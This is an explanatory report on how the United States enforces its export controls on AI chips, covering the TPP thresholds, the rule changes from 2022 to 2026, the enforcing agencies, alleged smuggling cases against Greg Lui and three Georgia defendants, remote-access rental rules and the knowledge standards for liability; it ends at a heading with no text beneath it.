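# Enforcing export controls on AI chips: denial orders, sanctions and prosecutions

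## The chip export rules and the agencies that enforce them

United States export controls on AI chips, introduced in October 2022, determine which advanced processors, and which servers containing them, may go to China and a changing list of other countries. Smuggling followed, and US officials have responded with prosecutions, civil fines, orders that cut a company off from American goods, a blacklist of foreign buyers, and financial sanctions. Different offices hold these powers and need different amounts of proof to use them. Most cases depend on a few definitions, and on dates, because the rules have changed almost every year.

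### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods that also have military uses. The regulations are based on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which the President signed on 13 August 2018 as part of a defense authorization act. ECRA lets BIS keep a list of controlled items, require licenses and forbid unauthorized shipments. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and take public comment before the rule takes effect, which helps explain why the chip controls have changed so abruptly.

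An export license is BIS's permission to send particular goods, in a set quantity, to a particular recipient for a particular use. Most goods don't need one. An item can be "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it, and still be exported without a license. Whether it needs one depends on its classification, destination, recipient and use. If it does, BIS and other agencies review the application under a published policy. The policy may be a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", which has no such presumption.

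The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines the activities that can need a license. An export is a shipment out of the United States, by any means. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the item stays where it is. The final destination determines which country an export or reexport is to, regardless of stops on the way. A crate of servers shipped from California to Shenzhen through Kuala Lumpur therefore counts as an export to China.

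### Why a US rule follows a chip from Taiwan

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips in these cases, has them manufactured in Taiwan. One of its chips could go from a Taiwanese factory to a reseller in Malaysia and on to China without entering the United States. BIS still claims jurisdiction under the foreign direct product rule.

The version for advanced computing has two parts, a product test and a destination test. Under the product test, the item must be among the controlled AI chips or computers, and it must either be the "direct product" of certain American technology or software or come from a factory whose equipment is such a product. Leading chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and machinery, so in practice an advanced AI chip nearly always meets this test. Any destination in the world now meets the destination test. Mondaq's *The Persistence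 Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a lawyers' commentary, describes the extreme case of an item built entirely abroad, with no American parts, that never passes through the United States and that BIS still controls.

U.S. jurisdiction over a chip does not mean that every sale needs a license. In 2024, a Malaysian reseller could lawfully own Nvidia servers and sell them to a Malaysian company that meant to use them in Malaysia. Shipping them to Shenzhen was a reexport to China and required a U.S. license.

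### Which chips and servers

BIS sorts goods by classification number. Number 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain them, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) explained when both were new. Some servers with these chips fall under other numbers, for instance because of their encryption features. Those numbers carry the suffix ".z" and the servers face the same controls, so installing a chip in a server does not exempt it.

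For processors the main test is total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do, in trillions per second. The industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed a manufacturer advertises. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of exactly 4,800.

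The H100 is the Nvidia chip that comes up most often in the early smuggling cases. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,979 trillion at 16 bits. Those figures assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. BIS counts only dense calculation, without the shortcut, which halves them. Multiplying the halved figures by their bit lengths gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 at 16 bits. The chip scores far lower at 32 bits (67 × 32 = 2,144), but BIS uses the highest value. The H100 therefore has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold.

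The newer H200 has the same TPP as the H100. According to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, Nvidia kept the H100's computing die and replaced the memory with a larger, faster stack.

If BIS limited only TPP, buyers could get around the rule by buying many small chips. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimeters. It controls any data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so a chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimeters is controlled because its density is about 6.7. A looser tier, 3A090.b, covers some weaker chips for a shorter list of countries. Chips that a company neither designs nor markets for data centers are controlled only if their TPP is at least 4,800, which excludes most gaming cards.

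### How the rules changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the original controls on 7 October 2022, and the control on servers took effect on 21 October. The controls applied to China, with a presumption that license applications would be denied. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies them on the grounds that China wants the chips for AI models that could help it match the American military, including by improving weapon design.

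That 2023 document was the second version of the rules and took effect on 17 November 2023. The 2022 test had measured both how fast a chip computes and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so a powerful chip with a slow enough connection was legal to sell to China. BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance density. It also extended the license requirement to more than forty countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the extension was meant to stop Chinese firms from buying through foreign subsidiaries. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not on the country list.

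In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, with different terms for different tiers of countries. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it. The worldwide license requirement stayed in the regulations for the next eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes confusion about which parts still applied.

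The US government then loosened the rules. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms on 15 January 2026. It moved applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is below both limits, and so is the H100, judging by its specifications.

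To qualify under the new policy, an exporter had to show that American customers would face no delays, and could send China and Macau no more than half as many units of the product as it had shipped to US users. The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory had to test samples of each shipment in the United States, so chips from Taiwan had to enter the country first, where they were subject to a 25 percent tariff that the President had proclaimed a day earlier. The policy covered only exports from the United States, so anyone applying to send the same chip to China from Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

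BIS then approved large exports, but relatively few chips were shipped. By 11 May 2026 it had approved 879,868 chips on 21 applications, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked for, according to congressional data in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China caused part of the delay, because it requires its own import approvals and did not let in the first deliveries until August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, and on 17 November said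 it had stopped shipping them. It gave no public reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

The latest rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It repealed the Diffusion Rule, introduced a control on foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw too high a risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports. Exports to the older country groups still need licenses, though Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes an exception for preapproved parties in the United Arab Emirates. BIS still reviews applications to export H200-class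 chips to China case by case and presumes denial for anything stronger.

Courts and BIS judge a shipment by the rule in force on the day it moved, even if the rule later changes. On 8 December 2025, the day of the H200 announcement, the Justice Department made public its charges against two men accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China, Jasper Ward reported for Reuters. The department calls the investigation Operation Gatekeeper. The charges did not legally conflict with the looser policy, because prosecutors said the scheme had run since at least November 2023, and the January 2026 policy improved the chance of getting a license but did not remove the need for one. The same principle applies when rules tighten. An exporter who sent H100 servers to a Malaysian company in 2024, for use in Malaysia, did not need the license that the same sale needs now.

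### Who enforces them

BIS writes and enforces the rules. Its Office of Export Enforcement employs criminal investigators, who can make arrests and carry out search warrants. BIS can also fine violators or bar them from trade without going to a criminal court. ECRA lets BIS officials work abroad, where they check buyers before a license is granted and look for the goods after delivery. They must follow the host country's laws, so its government's cooperation matters a good deal.

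Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Its National Security Division oversees export prosecutions, and US attorneys, the federal prosecutors for each district, do much of the courtroom work. The US attorney for the Southern District of Texas announced Operation Gatekeeper alongside the department.

Several agencies investigate the cases behind those prosecutions. The FBI gets involved through its counterintelligence work, when it suspects that a foreign government is behind the purchases. Homeland Security Investigations, part of the Department of Homeland Security, relies on customs law, which covers smuggling and false shipping papers. The Defense Criminal Investigative Service, part of the Pentagon inspector general's office, gets involved when military technology may reach an adversary. Their jurisdictions overlap, and agents from two or three of them often work on a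 case together.

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs financial sanctions under separate statutes, mainly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Complying with BIS's rules does not excuse a violation of OFAC's, or the reverse. Treasury's influence now extends beyond sanctions to export controls. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that, according to BIS, Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 chip rule.

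The government often uses more than one tool against the same party, because a foreign company beyond the reach of US courts may still depend on American goods or dollars.

| Tool | Who imposes it | On whom | On what proof | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | Justice Department charges; a jury convicts or the defendant pleads guilty | People and companies that US courts can reach | Willful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | Fines, forfeiture and, under ECRA, up to 20 years in prison per violation |
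| Civil penalty | BIS, by settlement or after an administrative hearing | People and companies, US or foreign | More likely than not that a violation occurred; usually no need to show intent | A fine, sometimes with required audits or a denial order |
| Denial order | BIS | Named people and companies, US or foreign | Temporary order: signs of an imminent violation, with no hearing. Longer order: a conviction, or a violation proved or settled | The party may take no part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and others may not supply it with such goods |
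| Entity List | A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, Treasury | Foreign parties | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to see a risk to US security or foreign policy | Sellers need a license, which BIS often presumes it will deny |
| Financial sanctions (SDN List) | OFAC | Mainly foreign parties | An administrative finding that the party meets the terms of a sanctions order, with no hearing beforehand | Banks freeze its US assets, and US persons may not deal with it |

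## How controlled chips are diverted to China

Diversion means moving an item to an end user, use or country other than the one declared or allowed. In the chip cases, the usual pattern is a sale to a company in Southeast Asia that looks legal on paper, after which somebody sends the servers on to China. The violation itself is an export, reexport or in-country transfer without a required license, and prosecutors use "divert" to describe how it happened. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* uses the word this way in announcing the case against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, who has pleaded not guilty.

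### What people confuse with diversion

Direct smuggling means shipping controlled chips straight to China without a license. A California dealer who sent a crate of H100 servers to Shenzhen this way in 2024 would have been smuggling directly. With no foreign buyer in between to make the shipment look lawful, the smuggler has to hide the contents, the destination or the shipment itself. In Operation Gatekeeper, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling AI technology out of the United States, and agents seized more than $50 million of chips bound for China and other restricted places. The federal crime of outbound smuggling is broader than direct smuggling. It covers knowingly sending goods out of the country in breach of any law, so prosecutors also charge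 it when the goods went through a third country.

When a dealer lawfully ships servers from California to a Malaysian company for use in Malaysia, the paperwork can be identical to that for servers that will be diverted to China. The two sales differ in what the buyer will do with the servers and what the dealer knows about it.

A sale to China can be lawful under the licensing policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in January 2026. A licensed H200 in a Chinese data center is where the exporter said it would be, but its owner could still divert it by passing it to a company that the license doesn't cover.

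Renting is harder to classify. A company in Shenzhen can pay a data center in Kuala Lumpur to use its chips over the internet. The chips stay at the declared address with the declared owner, but the Chinese company still gets the computing power that the export controls were meant to deny it.

### The Earthmade indictment

Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, also known as Yiu Kong Lui, of smuggling to China more than $300 million worth of servers containing graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Lui owns Earthmade Computer Inc., a computer dealer in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. A federal grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later.

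As an example of the alleged method, the indictment describes a purchase order for 27 servers that Lui sent to an American manufacturer in January 2024 (MyNewsLA, *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The servers held H100 chips (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*). The order was worth $7.614 million (Hindustan Times, *Greg Lui DOJ charges*), or $282,000 a server. If each server had the common eight-chip design, the order was for 216 H100s. Prosecutors haven't named the manufacturer (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026).

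Lui and a co-conspirator then allegedly had the servers shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list showed that the servers contained GPUs that could not go to China without a license. In March 2024 a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone on to a buyer in China.

In this account, the packing list described the goods accurately, but Lui and his co-conspirators allegedly lied about the customer. Prosecutors say they gave American manufacturers documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where the servers could go without a license, and that freight forwarders then carried the servers to China. TecnoAndroid's *Chip Nvidia in Cina*, an Italian report on the indictment, describes two larger shipments. In one, 92 servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, then to Hong Kong, and finally to a company in Hangzhou.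 For the other, of 100 H100 servers, Lui allegedly submitted papers for a fictitious buyer.

It is unclear who the final customers were. The FBI's head of counterintelligence said that Lui allegedly sold to the Chinese government, but the Hangzhou buyer is a company. The two descriptions may refer to different sales, or the company may have ties to the state.

Payment allegedly came back along the same route. According to the indictment, two Malaysian companies involved in the shipments paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. That is well short of the $300 million total, possibly because it covers only ten months and two payers.

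If the allegations are true, when Lui broke the law depends on what he knew at each stage. Buying the servers in California was legal, and sending them to Malaysia for use there would have been too. But if Lui already knew that the buyer was in China, the unlicensed export to China happened when the servers left Los Angeles, because export rules apply to the final destination. The trip from Malaysia to China was a second violation, an unlicensed reexport. If he had believed the Malaysian customer was real, prosecutors would have great difficulty making a criminal case over the shipment to Malaysia.

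Prosecutors allege that Lui did know. The March email is good evidence of where the 27 servers went, but someone else wrote it about two months after the order, so by itself it doesn't prove what Lui knew in January. The false customer documents are stronger evidence of his knowledge, if prosecutors can show that he knew they were false. They also bear on the main count, conspiracy to violate the export laws, which requires the government to prove an agreement. A seller who knowingly invented a buyer was presumably part of some agreement.

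Lui first appeared in court and was arraigned on 1 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail because of a "serious risk" that he would flee, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Press reports mention no plea, trial date or verdict, and he is presumed innocent. The other two counts are outbound smuggling and conspiracy to commit money laundering. The three counts carry maximum sentences totaling 50 years, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*.

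### Renting chips instead of buying them

In 2024 a Chinese company could get the computing power of 216 H100s without false paperwork by renting them from a data center in Malaysia. Chinese companies rented chips this way in several countries in the region, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The customer sent its programs and data to the chips over the internet and got the results back.

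BIS had told companies for years that its rules did not cover remote access to chips. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes the bureau's guidance that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

The October 2023 rule made the law less certain because its control on Chinese-owned companies abroad applied to chips sent "for an entity" of that kind. That clearly covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore buying its own servers. It was much less clear whether it covered a Singaporean data center that bought servers and rented them to Chinese customers, and many companies assumed it did not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National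 Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China, while others stayed in Southeast Asia and were used remotely by Chinese customers, but import figures don't show how many did each.

BIS now reads the 2023 wording to mean that exporters have needed a license since then if a Chinese company was the real purchaser, even indirectly, or if it remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. The control "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments that a Chinese company receives, according to the passage that Holland & Knight quotes. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Rentals in which Chinese customers used less than half of a data center needed no license until 19 November 2026.

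### The interim final rule of November 2026

An interim final rule takes effect immediately, and the agency collects comments afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security is accepting comments on this rule until 19 January 2027.

Its main addition to the regulations is section 744.24. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips or servers now needs a license if they know that the items are going to a foreign data center that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Those companies are the ones with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

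12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center may therefore give such customers access to up to 757 H100s. Exceeding the limit takes 95 eight-chip servers, which would cost about $27 million at the price in the Earthmade indictment. It takes only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have a TPP of about 54,000 each. The 216 chips in Lui's order have a combined TPP of about 3.4 million, so a data center with no other Chinese customers could rent out that many without a license under section 744.24.

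BIS counts computing power across "linked data centers" that work as a single pool, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings. It also counts indirect access, so if a Japanese company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, that computing power counts towards the 12 million.

Under these rules, a seller who is aware that a prohibited use is highly probable counts as knowing about it, and BIS has made it harder for sellers to claim ignorance. A seller must find out from the data center how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers must also warn recipients that a later switch to restricted rentals needs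 a license, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

The rule also applies to operators whose chips are already installed. If a data center starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, BIS treats the new end use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license even though the chips haven't moved. Operators that were already renting above that amount when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", in the words of the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that such a license would lift.

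The control does not cover two kinds of rental. One is computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products for an online shop, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The other is rental from a data center in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not prevent a Chinese company from renting a chip that stays in Virginia.

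### Five new countries and the United Arab Emirates

The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil addresses physical diversion and also covers transfers within those countries. BIS reviews applications case by case and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and how much it cooperates with BIS. The requirement applies regardless of how the chips will be used, so it has no minimum amount of computing power.

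The exemption for recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent applies only if the supplier reports the parties, products, quantities and final destination each month, according to National Law Review (2026). The exemption doesn't extend to section 744.24, so an American company's data center in Malaysia can receive chips without a license for Malaysia but needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

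Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates as a sixth country with a new license requirement, but BIS's own summary, WilmerHale and National Law Review name only the other five. Holland & Knight probably counted as new a requirement that the November rule carried over. The Emirates were already on the 2023 list, and in July 2026 BIS moved the country into a more favored group but kept the requirement for advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). BIS exempted a list of approved recipients, among them Emirati government agencies, eight American companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and, for 270 days, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42. An exporter needed a license to send H100s to an unapproved Emirati buyer before November and still needs one now.

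### Arguments for and against the rule

The scheme that prosecutors describe in the Earthmade indictment worked because a sale to Malaysia needed no license, so BIS did not have to review the customer before the servers shipped. Under the new rule, the same order would need a license application, and BIS could ask who the buyer was, what it did and where it would install 27 servers. Shipping without a license would be a violation even if the servers never left Malaysia, so investigators would not have to trace them to China. This would improve enforcement without relying on the more disputed parts of the rule.

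The argument for controlling chip rentals is that if export controls are meant to keep Chinese developers from training powerful models on American chips, it makes little difference whether the chips are in Shenzhen or Kuala Lumpur. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presents its remote access rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in other countries.

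Critics question whether BIS has the power to control chip rentals. ECRA gives it authority over the movement of goods, software and technology, but renting out a computer is a service. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its authority to cloud computing, and Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale sees that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed the bill. BIS argues that a new end use is a transfer of the chip, which is at least consistent with its older definitions. The objection applies only to the rental controls, since requiring a license to send a server to Malaysia is an ordinary use of the statute.

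The complaint about fairness is stronger, because companies that relied on BIS's published guidance are now learning that some of their rentals needed a license as far back as 2023. National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition was there all along and nobody had noticed. These companies can either report themselves, admitting to a violation they may not have known was possible, or keep quiet and risk BIS finding out.

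The customer checks will work best on honest data centers, because an operator willing to forge a buyer's papers can also forge a customer list. The checks will cover many fairly small operators, because the threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule let one customer buy each year without a license. Renting gave Chinese companies an apparently legal alternative to smuggled chips, so some of the demand that the rule shuts out of foreign data centers may go to smugglers or to Chinese-made chips instead.

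Diversion can also move to other countries. The 2023 rule left out Malaysia and Singapore, through which Lui allegedly sent his servers. BIS has partly anticipated this. The Commerce Department can add countries to the new list and has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

The exemption for American companies is harder to defend as a measure against diversion. It treats an American headquarters as a sign that a recipient is reliable, and depends on suppliers' monthly reports to catch recipients that are not. The exemption would not have covered Lui's alleged sales, because the declared customers were foreign. But the company that allegedly supplied the false documents was American, with its office near Los Angeles.

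## What an exporter must know to break the law

When a controlled server reaches China without a license, American law treats the people who handled it differently depending on whether they knew where it was going, suspected it, or had no idea. BIS can fine a company for an honest mistake, but several of its rules apply only to people with "knowledge", which the regulations define broadly enough to include strong suspicion. A prison sentence requires proof that the person acted willfully.

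### Strict liability, knowledge and willfulness

The broadest violation listed in section 764.2 of the EAR is 764.2(a), which forbids any transaction contrary to the export statute, the regulations or a license. The text in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* does not require any particular state of mind, so liability is strict. Suppose that in 2024 a dealer looked up the wrong classification number for an H100 server and shipped it to Vietnam, believing that it needed no license. The dealer violated 764.2(a), and BIS could impose a civil penalty without showing that the dealer should have known better. State of mind matters more when BIS chooses the penalty. Guidelines from BIS (2011) made heavier fines and denial orders more likely for gross negligence, willful blindness and knowing or willful violations.

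In 2024, a seller was not strictly liable if its Malaysian buyer decided only after delivery to resell the chips to Shenzhen. If the buyer had planned the resale all along, the seller's own shipment was arguably an export to China. BIS has little reason to punish a seller that checked carefully and was deceived, but the regulations would let it try.

Section 764.2(e) forbids anyone to sell, store, transport, finance or otherwise service an item knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. The rule applies even to people who have never exported anything, such as a warehouse owner or a lender.

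Section 772.1 defines knowledge of a circumstance to include certainty and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", wording that BIS quoted in a 2004 rule proposal. Investigators can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. A seller who suspects that a Thai customer is a front, and therefore decides not to ask, can't use ignorance as a defense. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant Sized Penalties* (2025) reports that BIS used this wider part of the definition in July 2025, in a settlement that depended on what a design-software company had "reason to know". NYU dates the standard to 1996.

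The definition sets no numerical threshold for a high probability and leaves open when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. Discussing BIS's charges against Amplifier Research, Export Law Blog asked whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's. GW Thompson Law had a similar doubt about an exporter that received an outside warning that the recipient may never have read.

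Section 764.3(b), which implements ECRA, imposes criminal liability on anyone who willfully commits, attempts or conspires to commit a violation, and allows fines of up to $1 million as well as prison. It doesn't define "willfully". Courts generally follow the Supreme Court's reading in *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 firearms case, under which the defendant must have known that the conduct was unlawful but needn't have known which rule it broke.

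A dealer who knows that servers are going to Shenzhen but sincerely believes the sale needs no license hasn't acted willfully. That defense is hard to maintain if the dealer also invented a customer in Kuala Lumpur, because people who think a sale is legal rarely forge the paperwork. The false papers alleged in the Earthmade case would therefore be evidence of willfulness as well as knowledge.

### Red flags and end-user certificates

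A red flag is a fact about a customer or an order that should make a seller suspect diversion. The EAR has long included a general list of red flags. In May 2025 BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists eleven red flags for AI chips and seven steps for checking customers.

Several of the flags concern who the customer is. It may place a large order but have only a residential address, have almost no online presence, or give an address that turns out to be a law office or a shipping company. Others concern where the chips will go. The installation address may be unknown, or the customer may not disclose where its parent company is headquartered. A data center may be unable to confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers, and a cloud provider may be unable to confirm that its users aren't headquartered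 in China.

One red flag applies to any customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began. It covers many smugglers' front companies, but also many honest businesses that took up AI later. The flag is therefore a reason to ask questions, but weak evidence on its own.

BIS tells sellers to find out when a new customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. Sellers should also warn the customer about the license rules and get a signed end-user certification naming the parties, the end user and the intended use. A data center should attest in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the equipment. BIS also recommends visiting the site or using an independent auditor, and gives extra scrutiny to data centers of 10 megawatts or more. Ten megawatts would power about a thousand servers with eight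 H100 chips each, at roughly 10 kilowatts per server.

The certificate moves some of the legal risk to the buyer. Section 764.2(g) prohibits false statements made to bring about an export, including those that reach the government indirectly through another person. The buyer's statement remains in effect after signing, so a buyer whose plans change must notify BIS in writing. The certificate is evidence of the seller's good faith, but it doesn't protect a seller who has other reasons to believe it is false.

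Skipping these steps was not in itself a violation under the 2025 guidance, which describes what companies "should" do. But if the chips later turned up in China, BIS could argue that the seller had avoided the facts, and the guidance warns exporters not to "self-blind". Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interprets the bureau's statements of that month as preparation for such cases.

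### The order for 750 servers

In March 2026 prosecutors in Georgia charged three men with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. The alleged scheme encountered most of the safeguards that BIS later recommended, and it failed. Stanley Yi Zheng lives in Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly in New York State and Tommy Shad English in Atlanta. English ran a technology distributor, Kelly a consulting business, and Zheng a company that supposedly sold fitness electronics, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

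In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, claiming to act for a business in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a license for export to China. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" that the servers weren't destined for China or any other country under the stricter rules. Exporting them to Thailand didn't require a license, so the sale as he described it was lawful. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million toward the order.

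While the seller was preparing a compliance review, English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. The seller replied that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was among the recipients. It added that Zheng's company was based in China and that American companies could not sell to businesses headquartered there. In early February the chip maker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The seller put the order on hold and refunded the money, CRN reports.

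Prosecutors didn't name the seller or the chip maker in the charges. CRN concludes from a model number on a purchase order that the seller was probably Super Micro and the chip maker probably Nvidia. Prosecutors haven't accused either company of wrongdoing in this case. CRN also gives a smaller figure for the order, 232 servers worth $61.8 million, which may be part of the 750.

According to the complaints, English tried again in April 2024 with a different Thai company, an order for 500 servers and another signed certification. That sale also failed. It is a little surprising that the order got as far as a certification, because English's previous order with the same seller had fallen through when nobody could find the end user.

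Meanwhile, someone had sent BIS an anonymous tip with screenshots of the emails. The text messages came to light two years later, in February 2026, when border officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport on his arrival from Rome. They detained his phone and laptop, and the phone contained a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership".

In June 2023 Kelly told the group that the seller wanted more information about English's company, and English answered, "I fake these weeks ago." A month later Zheng posted what the chips were worth in China. Prosecutors argue that this post shows all three knew the destination. On its own it is weaker evidence than they claim, because a price in China could come up in a conversation about the market. The messages from March 2024 are much more direct. Kelly drafted an appeal for partners who could "act as a pass through" for customers in China, which he described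 as a banned country. Zheng told him to remove every reference to China because it would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation. If the messages are authentic, they are strong evidence that both men acted willfully, because they show that the men knew about the law as well as the destination.

English's position is more open to argument. In one message he wrote, "Only thing I ask is nothing illegally is going on", and asked for that in writing. His lawyers could argue that he was being careful to keep the deal legal, and prosecutors could answer that he already suspected it was illegal and wanted to protect himself. The seller's January email may matter more. In it, the seller told him that sales to Chinese companies were off limits, and English allegedly signed the second certification about three months later.

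### How prosecutors can charge a conspiracy without an export

No server in this case left the seller, so nobody exported anything illegally, but conspiring to do so is itself a crime. The government must prove that at least two people agreed to break the export laws and that each defendant joined knowingly and willfully. Under the general federal conspiracy statute, it must also prove that one of them took a step to carry out the plan. The step can be legal, such as sending a purchase order or paying a deposit. ECRA covers conspiracy and attempt separately, and section 764.2(d) lets BIS treat an agreement to violate the rules as a civil violation too.

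It is no defense that the chip maker's check would have stopped the shipment anyway. The refund affects the harm done and probably any sentence, but the alleged agreement already existed when the money arrived. Zheng allegedly reassured Kelly that they were only talking and that "no one can hold it as evidence". In a conspiracy case, conversations are usually the main evidence because people use them to reach an agreement.

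The case therefore depends mainly on the defendants' intent, since prosecutors have no diverted server to show a jury. Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the government asked the court to hold him without bail. Kelly and English surrendered three days later. The charges are in criminal complaints, preliminary accusations that prosecutors normally follow with a grand jury indictment. No indictment, plea or trial date had become public by early December, and the law presumes all three innocent.

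### What should the chip maker and the server maker have known?

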